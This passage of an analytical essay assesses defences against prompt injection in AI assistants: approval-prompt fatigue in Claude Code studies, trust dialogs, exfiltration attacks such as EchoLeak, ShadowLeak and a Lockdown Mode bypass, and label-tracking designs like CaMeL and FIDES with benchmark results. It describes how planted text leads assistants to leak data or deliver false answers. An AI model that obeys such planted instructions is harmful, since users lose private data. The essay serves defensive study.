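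Those warnings had an advantage that approval prompts lack. The company placed them only on simulated phishing emails, so a warning always meant that something was wrong, and participants may have learned this. Approval prompts appear all day, and nearly all concern harmless actions.

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which by default used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. This does not prove that they were careless, since a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the actions were safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for whole tasks. This suggests that many of them read the plans, but it is weak evidence of their sense of danger, since people may reject a plan just because they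 want something else.

To find out how well people review approval prompts, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The action classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed.

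Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they see it. Part of the drop may instead come from testers who approve everything quickly, since they also see more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

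The experiment has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. They knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, although they didn't know which behaviour mattered. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default, and it benefits if agents can work longer without interruption, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, refusal rates would have to be several times higher for prompts to be a dependable control, and the commands in the test were "clearly dangerous", whereas an attacker would try to make a command look routine.

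Unlike a lower click rate, an approval prompt does change the exposure calculation. If the planted instruction leads to an action that needs approval, and the user refuses a share s of such prompts, the risk becomes

1 − (1 − r × o × (1 − s))^n.

Using the same invented figures as before, if the employee refuses 13.6% of dangerous requests, as the testers did (s = 13.6%), her risk over 50 requests falls from 9.5% to 8.3%. If she refuses 5%, as testers did in long sessions, it is 9.1%. If she refused 89%, the classifier's rate, it would be 1.1%. The formula ignores the possibility that one refusal might alert her to the attack and end it. It also assumes that dangerous office tasks are as easy to recognise as dangerous commands, which nobody has established.

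Many users had already found ways to avoid the decision. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Adams and Sasse found that users worked around password rules in much the same way.

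Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the sample contained only flagged sessions and another model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, and they may use manual approval for different kinds of work.

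From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on these plans, so the change will affect people who have never written software. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems. According to its figures, auto mode replaces a weak human check with a stronger automatic one, but the classifier missed 11% of commands meant to be obvious.

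### Prompts that ask for trust

Some products ask for approval once, before any work begins. The user chooses in a trust dialog whether to trust a whole project or folder. If she agrees, the assistant has more freedom with everything in it, including text she hasn't read.

Vendors sometimes rely on this agreement when they decide what counts as a flaw. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes weaknesses that the company Forever Security found in AI coding assistants. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports, citing the dialog in which the developer agrees to trust a project. Gal Weizman of Forever replied that an assistant is unusable in a project the user doesn't trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". He gave no figures, but his reasoning is good. Anthropic may also hold its position less firmly than it suggests,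 since it accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's.

A trust dialog also records users' consent without giving them any information to base it on. To know whether a project is safe for an assistant to read, a developer would have to inspect every file in it, including the parts that a normal display hides, which few could do.

Even a prompt about one specific action can mislead, because untrusted content can influence what the prompt shows. A harmful step may then look like a sensible part of the user's own task. This happened in Zenity's attack on Google Drive files, where reading the plan carefully would probably not have protected the user.

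Some attacks never produce an approval prompt. EchoLeak only needed a picture to load, which neither the vendor nor the user would have thought needed permission. A vendor could ask for approval before loading each picture, but this would add to the many prompts that people already approve without reading.

Prompts are likely to work best when they are rare and concern something only the user knows, such as whether she meant to email a particular person or spend a particular sum. She has no special knowledge of whether a long command or an encoded address is safe. This is an inference from the results above, since the experiment on Claude Code did not compare different kinds of prompt.

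### What users and administrators can still do

A defender of user-centred security can reply that people make many decisions besides clicking and approving. Users and administrators also choose which connectors to switch on, what an assistant may do and which tasks to give it. They can take their time over these choices, and the attacker's text can't influence them because it hasn't arrived yet. In the unread-email example, somebody decided months earlier to connect the assistant to a mailbox that accepts mail from strangers.

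This is a good reply, and it is compatible with the claim that users make no decision at the moment of attack that training could improve. The earlier decisions also affect the calculation directly. Disconnecting the mailbox brings r to zero for every planted email, but it makes the assistant much less useful. A narrow task may also help. A request to summarize one named document is less likely to require a search of the employee's mail than a request for everything about a project, though whether the assistant keeps to that document depends on the product.

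Administrators are better placed than individual users to make these choices. One decision can cover a whole organisation, and repeated prompts don't weaken it. Garner Health, for example, used a central setting to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Administrators of Claude Code can also fix the default mode, switch auto mode off, or add rules that forbid certain actions even when an employee asks for them. Judging by the figures on user-written rules, many people left to configure an agent themselves will remove whatever interrupts them. Those figures come from software developers, who probably understand the risks better than most office workers do but also see far more prompts.

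Administrators still need accurate information, and vendor documentation does not always provide it, as the sandbox flaw in ReLeak showed. Checking which connectors are active is much easier than checking what each one can reach.

The benefit of teaching people to make these choices is uncertain. The phishing studies described above measured clicks, unsafe actions and reports of suspicious mail. None tested whether teaching employees to choose connectors or limit an agent's permissions reduced successful attacks. In the meta-analysis, training changed people's knowledge much more clearly than their behaviour, which is some reason for caution. But choosing a setting once differs from staying alert through thousands of emails, and an administrator with a checklist may need little more than the knowledge that training seems to improve. A trial could test this fairly cheaply by teaching one group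 of administrators and not another, then comparing their settings a few months later.

Users can also report odd behaviour by an assistant, such as a message they didn't write, a new calendar event or an unexpected change to its memory. Encouragingly, employees in Lain and colleagues' study kept using the reporting button for more than a year, and those who learned that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more. A company could add a similar button to its assistant.

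Reports about assistants might be less accurate than reports of phishing. Assistants often give strange answers for innocent reasons, and users cannot easily tell whether a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake is the cause. If 2% of answers looked odd for innocent reasons, one in 100,000 looked odd because of an attack, and users reported every odd answer, about one report in 2,000 would concern an attack. A filter could sort the phishing reports because it had the suspicious emails to examine. To sort reports about an assistant, the security team would need the passages the assistant retrieved for each answer, which only some organisations can see.

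## Tests of designs that limit what a deceived assistant can do

Several defences assume that a model will sometimes follow an attacker's text. Each removes something the attacker needs: a way to get text to the model, a way to get data out, or the authority to act. These defences don't depend on anyone noticing an attack as it happens, but someone has to choose the design beforehand and accept an assistant that does less.

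### Keeping outside mail out

The most direct measure is to keep strangers' text out of the context. *Agents Rule of Two* describes a version of Meta's example email assistant, Email-Bot, that processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. It can still search private mail and send replies. Reddy and Gujral similarly propose that Copilot answer from internal sources by default.

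Such a filter needs a reliable way to tell who wrote a text. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, note that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses using the DMARC standard. This helps against forged addresses, but a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email or quote it in a reply, so that planted text arrives from an approved sender. A message that copies itself, like Morris II, would also get through if it came from the assistant of someone the victim knows. For an agent that writes company software, Meta suggests tracking the authorship of all data and having people review anything the filter wrongly excludes. An email filter would similarly have to trace each quoted passage to its author.

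Meta doesn't report how many attacks such a filter stops or how many useful messages it blocks. The loss of useful messages would vary a great deal between jobs, since a sales team works mostly from outsiders' emails, while a team that writes internal reports might hardly need them.

### Closing the ways out

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode keeps outside content in the context but restricts how data can leave. The company launched it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the limits are deterministic, meaning they apply whatever the model does.

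In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored. A deceived model can still put private details into a web address, as in ShadowLeak, but no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off Agent Mode, file downloads and Deep Research, the feature that ShadowLeak exploited. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT also may not display images in its answers, which would close the route used in EchoLeak.

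The mode does not stop the model from following planted text, so an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still produce a wrong answer. It leaves memory unchanged and does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Willison (2026), who has long argued for removing one element of his "lethal trifecta", wrote that the mode "looks really good to me".

Neither OpenAI page gives a count of attacks stopped or tasks lost. OpenAI describes the mode as unnecessary for most users and intends it for people such as executives and security teams. The routes it closes therefore stay open for most users unless they turn it on. Those who do can still switch it off for a single chat, and they have a reason to when they need a live web page.

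The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that Check Point, a security company, found a flaw in ChatGPT's previews of web code that defeated Lockdown Mode, and that OpenAI fixed it on 18 September 2026. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had described another overlooked route for data to leak, this one from the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. ReLeak exploited a similar failure in Copilot. The vendor has to find every such route, including those in features that have nothing to do with the model.

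### Giving the agent less authority

Meta's rule allows an agent only two of three risky properties in a session. An Email-Bot that reads strangers' mail and searches private mail could therefore send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person had checked the draft. A research agent could browse the web freely if its browser had no saved logins. Zenity's attacks on ChatGPT Atlas would have achieved much less in such a browser, because they relied on the user's open WhatsApp and Amazon accounts.

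An agent may change its combination of properties during a session, but the order matters. In Meta's example, an agent first uses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss must be permanent because planted text from the web may still be in the agent's context.

If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval. Human approval brings back the approval prompt, which testers of Claude Code usually accepted even when the command was dangerous. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

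The rule is easy to apply but coarse, since an agent that can read one private file counts the same as one that can read everything. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose more specific restrictions. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns:

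| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if the text is only in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | The material those actions handle, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
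| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads outside data, and the planning model handles the results without seeing them | The results |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | The values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The answer, if the text is in the retrieved material |

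Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss at a fixed address. An attacker's calendar invitation can't add a third action or change the recipient, but it can change the content of the email.

Map-reduce limits the damage further where the task allows it. If an agent has to find this month's invoices, a separate model can read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly included, but the attacker could also have achieved that by sending a fake invoice.

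Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they give up some generality. Their case study of an email assistant shows that, as in the case of Alice and Bob, planted text can still make the assistant hide confidential details in a reply to the attacker. Here the details are hidden using characters that don't appear on screen. Neither a fixed plan nor a second model prevents this, because the user asked the assistant to send the reply.

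### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, combines a fixed program with a check on the data that the program handles. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2025. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison had proposed two years earlier, and on capabilities of the kind Hardy recommended. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its main parts:

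- The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It does not read untrusted content.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted content and extracts what the program needs. It has no tools.
- The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It attaches a label to every value, recording the value's sources and who may read it.
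- Policies, also ordinary code, examine those labels before a tool runs and allow or deny the call.

In an invented example, the employee asks her assistant to send the project plan to Bob at the address in his latest email. An attacker has sent a newer email under Bob's name, giving a different address and telling the assistant to send the whole project folder as well.

The privileged model reads only her request and writes a program like this:

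```
mail     = latest_email(from_name="Bob")
address  = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", mail)
document = find_file("project plan")
send(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The interpreter fetches the attacker's email and labels it as coming from outside. The quarantined model reads the email and may be completely deceived. But that model can only return a value for `address`, and no line of the program sends the whole folder, so the attacker's instruction to send it has no effect.

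The false address is more dangerous because the program sends the document to whatever address the quarantined model returns. A fixed plan alone would therefore deliver it to the attacker. The labels are meant to prevent this. The address keeps the label that marks the email as an outside source, and the document's label lists the employee, Bob and two colleagues as permitted readers.

Suppose the company's policy allows a document to go to an address that the user typed herself, or to anyone already permitted to read it. The attacker's address meets neither condition, so the interpreter refuses to send the document. If the newest email had really come from Bob and contained his address from the document's list of permitted readers, the policy would have allowed the document to be sent. But if Bob had given a new private address, the policy would have blocked a legitimate request.

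Tests support the claim that the labels are essential. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports rerunning CaMeL with its policies off and on. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the MiMo-v2.5 model. Turning them on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

### How FIDES tracks labels through an agent

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, uses similar labels but lets the agent choose each step as it goes. An ordinary agent adds every tool result to its context. FIDES first compares the result's label with the context's. If the result is less trusted, it stores the result in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.

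Labels combine by fixed rules. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read every source may read the result. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a summary of both has the readers

{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}.

A policy can then require that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient come from trusted data, while allowing untrusted text in the message itself. In the project plan example, FIDES could block the use of an address extracted from an outside email.

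FIDES differs from CaMeL mainly when the agent can't continue without knowing what a variable contains. FIDES lets the planning model read the variable, but the whole context then becomes untrusted and the policies block most consequential actions. Alternatively, a quarantined model can answer a restricted question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, so that the planning model receives only a yes or no. An attacker can make that answer wrong, but can hardly fit a new instruction into it.

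### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks using GPT-4o. The table gives the average completion rate across AgentDojo's four simulated environments without an attack. The attack counts leave out cases that the benchmark wrongly recorded as successes.

| Agent | Label checks | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Off | 84.3% | 152 |
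| Ordinary agent | On | 41.9% | 0 |
| Agent that never sees tool results | Off | 46.5% | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 50.0% | 0 |

FIDES stopped every attack but completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended agent. About 24 points of that loss occurred even with the policy checks off, because GPT-4o often mishandled variables or made unnecessary calls. A better model should recover some of this loss. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, completion in the travel environment rose from 41% to 68%. The losses caused by the policy checks are harder to recover, since many of the blocked tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file.

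CaMeL did about as well in a more recent test. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49. It blocked a plan in at least 17 tasks. They didn't run an undefended agent for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the 48 failures CaMeL caused.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, also found that CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, protected agents well but made them less useful to varying degrees. Attacks on the protected agents mostly succeeded in no more than a few per cent of cases, compared with 34.7% against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash. The protected agents completed between about a quarter and two-thirds of the tasks, depending on the model and the defence.

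There is less evidence on how much time and work these designs require. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was "significantly slower" than defences based on prompts or filters, partly because its programs are longer than an ordinary agent's tool calls. Developers also have to specify the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model writes code to handle results it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, reports that reasonable performance required these specifications but describes writing them as a modest, one-time job.

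### Whether the comparison is fair

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that these comparisons make secure designs look worse than they are. They accept that such designs can reduce task completion by up to 30% and use more tokens. But they object that the protected agent has to finish without help, while the undefended one gets credit for actions that many products would require a person to approve.

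Their alternative measure, TCR@k, is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k human approvals per task. They also count the total approvals needed across all completed tasks. A basic label-tracking agent needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals than an agent without labels, with no loss in completion, because it asked only about actions that weren't already allowed under the policy.

Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, is a successor to FIDES that also gives the planning model the policies, so the model can avoid plans the system would block. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any user approvals, and when approvals were used, it reduced their number by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action, so an emailed list of ten jobs requires one question instead of ten.

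The argument is good for products that ask before each consequential action. It is weaker for products that have stopped asking, such as Claude Code in auto mode, because their users will compare a secure agent with one that finishes the job uninterrupted. Fewer prompts may make people read each one more carefully, but Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user approves legitimate actions and did not test whether people catch malicious ones. Vouching for an email has the same weakness as a trust dialog, since the user may not see all the text she is vouching for.

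Other successors try to reduce these drawbacks. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the finished program before it runs and has the privileged model repair any plan that breaks a rule, which avoids running steps that would end in a refusal. It could check 22 of 28 CaMeL policies in advance, while the other six depended on facts known only during the task. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that a design called RANDORI achieved near-perfect security without reducing usefulness. If others can reproduce that result, the losses in the FIDES table may reflect early designs more than label tracking in general.

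### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees cover only an agent's actions, so an attacker can still mislead the user without changing them. If the employee asks for a summary of three emails, planted text in one can make the quarantined model return an empty or false summary. The suppliers in Wang and colleagues' shopping experiments needed only to influence the assistant's advice.

The assistant's answer can also leak data. By default, Costa and colleagues treat a response to the user as harmless and check policies only before tool calls, though their design allows an earlier check. Under that default, a quarantined model that had received both the attacker's email and the confidential documents could write an answer like the one in EchoLeak, and the employee's software could load the image in it. Label tracking therefore needs either a check on the final answer or a display that doesn't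 load outside images.

Attackers can also supply false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested this against CaMeL, with additional policies covering the final answer. Under normal policies, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded. A strict version stopped all of them by also tracking implicit flows, in which an untrusted value affects which of two steps is taken without being passed on. Complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark, according to the paper.

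A policy also depends on accurate labels. In the FIDES test, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field where AgentDojo plants an attack. That is a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but it gave FIDES information no company will have. If a company labels its shared documents as trusted and later lets a supplier edit one, the system could allow data theft even while working as designed.

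Open-ended tasks are the hardest to accommodate because the right plan depends on what the agent reads. If a user asks an agent to complete the jobs on her to-do list, it can't choose its actions before opening the list. Costa and colleagues count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as open-ended, and about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. In one such task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a run of this task on CaMeL without policies, in which the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The plan was fixed in advance, but it restricted nothing because the file's author could choose which tool the agent used.

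Browsing raises the same difficulty, since an agent usually has to look at a page to know what to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design so that one model writes a single plan, with loops and alternative branches, before a separate model looks at the screen. A misleading page could still influence which branch the agent takes, and a page the plan does not cover may leave the agent unable to continue.

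### Who has to act

In a hosted assistant, only the vendor can decide whether outside emails share a context with internal files or whether an answer loads pictures. The vendor can also repair the product for everyone at once, but customers often can't inspect the repair. After Check Point reported the Lockdown Mode flaw, OpenAI told Check Point that it had removed the permissions responsible. According to Infocom, a Greek technology news site, Check Point retested its method and confirmed that it no longer worked. Customers have to rely on that test, which covered one technique and could not rule out others.

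Customers still control part of their exposure. In company workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable connected apps, and administrators choose which apps and actions are available to users in that mode. OpenAI advises against allowing any action that writes data where an attacker might see it. It considers reading from trusted apps less risky for leaking data, though the apps can still supply the confidential material. In its guide for businesses, OpenAI also makes customers' security teams responsible for verifying whom an agent is acting for.

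Administrators often can't check everything an app can reach, but limiting its access to sensitive files reduces what an attacker can take, even when the vendor has made an unknown mistake. As Infocom points out, such controls limit the harm from a flaw in the platform but don't fix it.

A company that builds its own agent has more control but also more work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends the design for businesses that can't retrain a model but need rules they can verify. Such a business would have to label its data, write a policy for each tool and update both whenever it connected a new service. Employees could do little of this. But they would complain when a policy blocked their work, and those complaints would be one of the main pressures on the company to loosen it.
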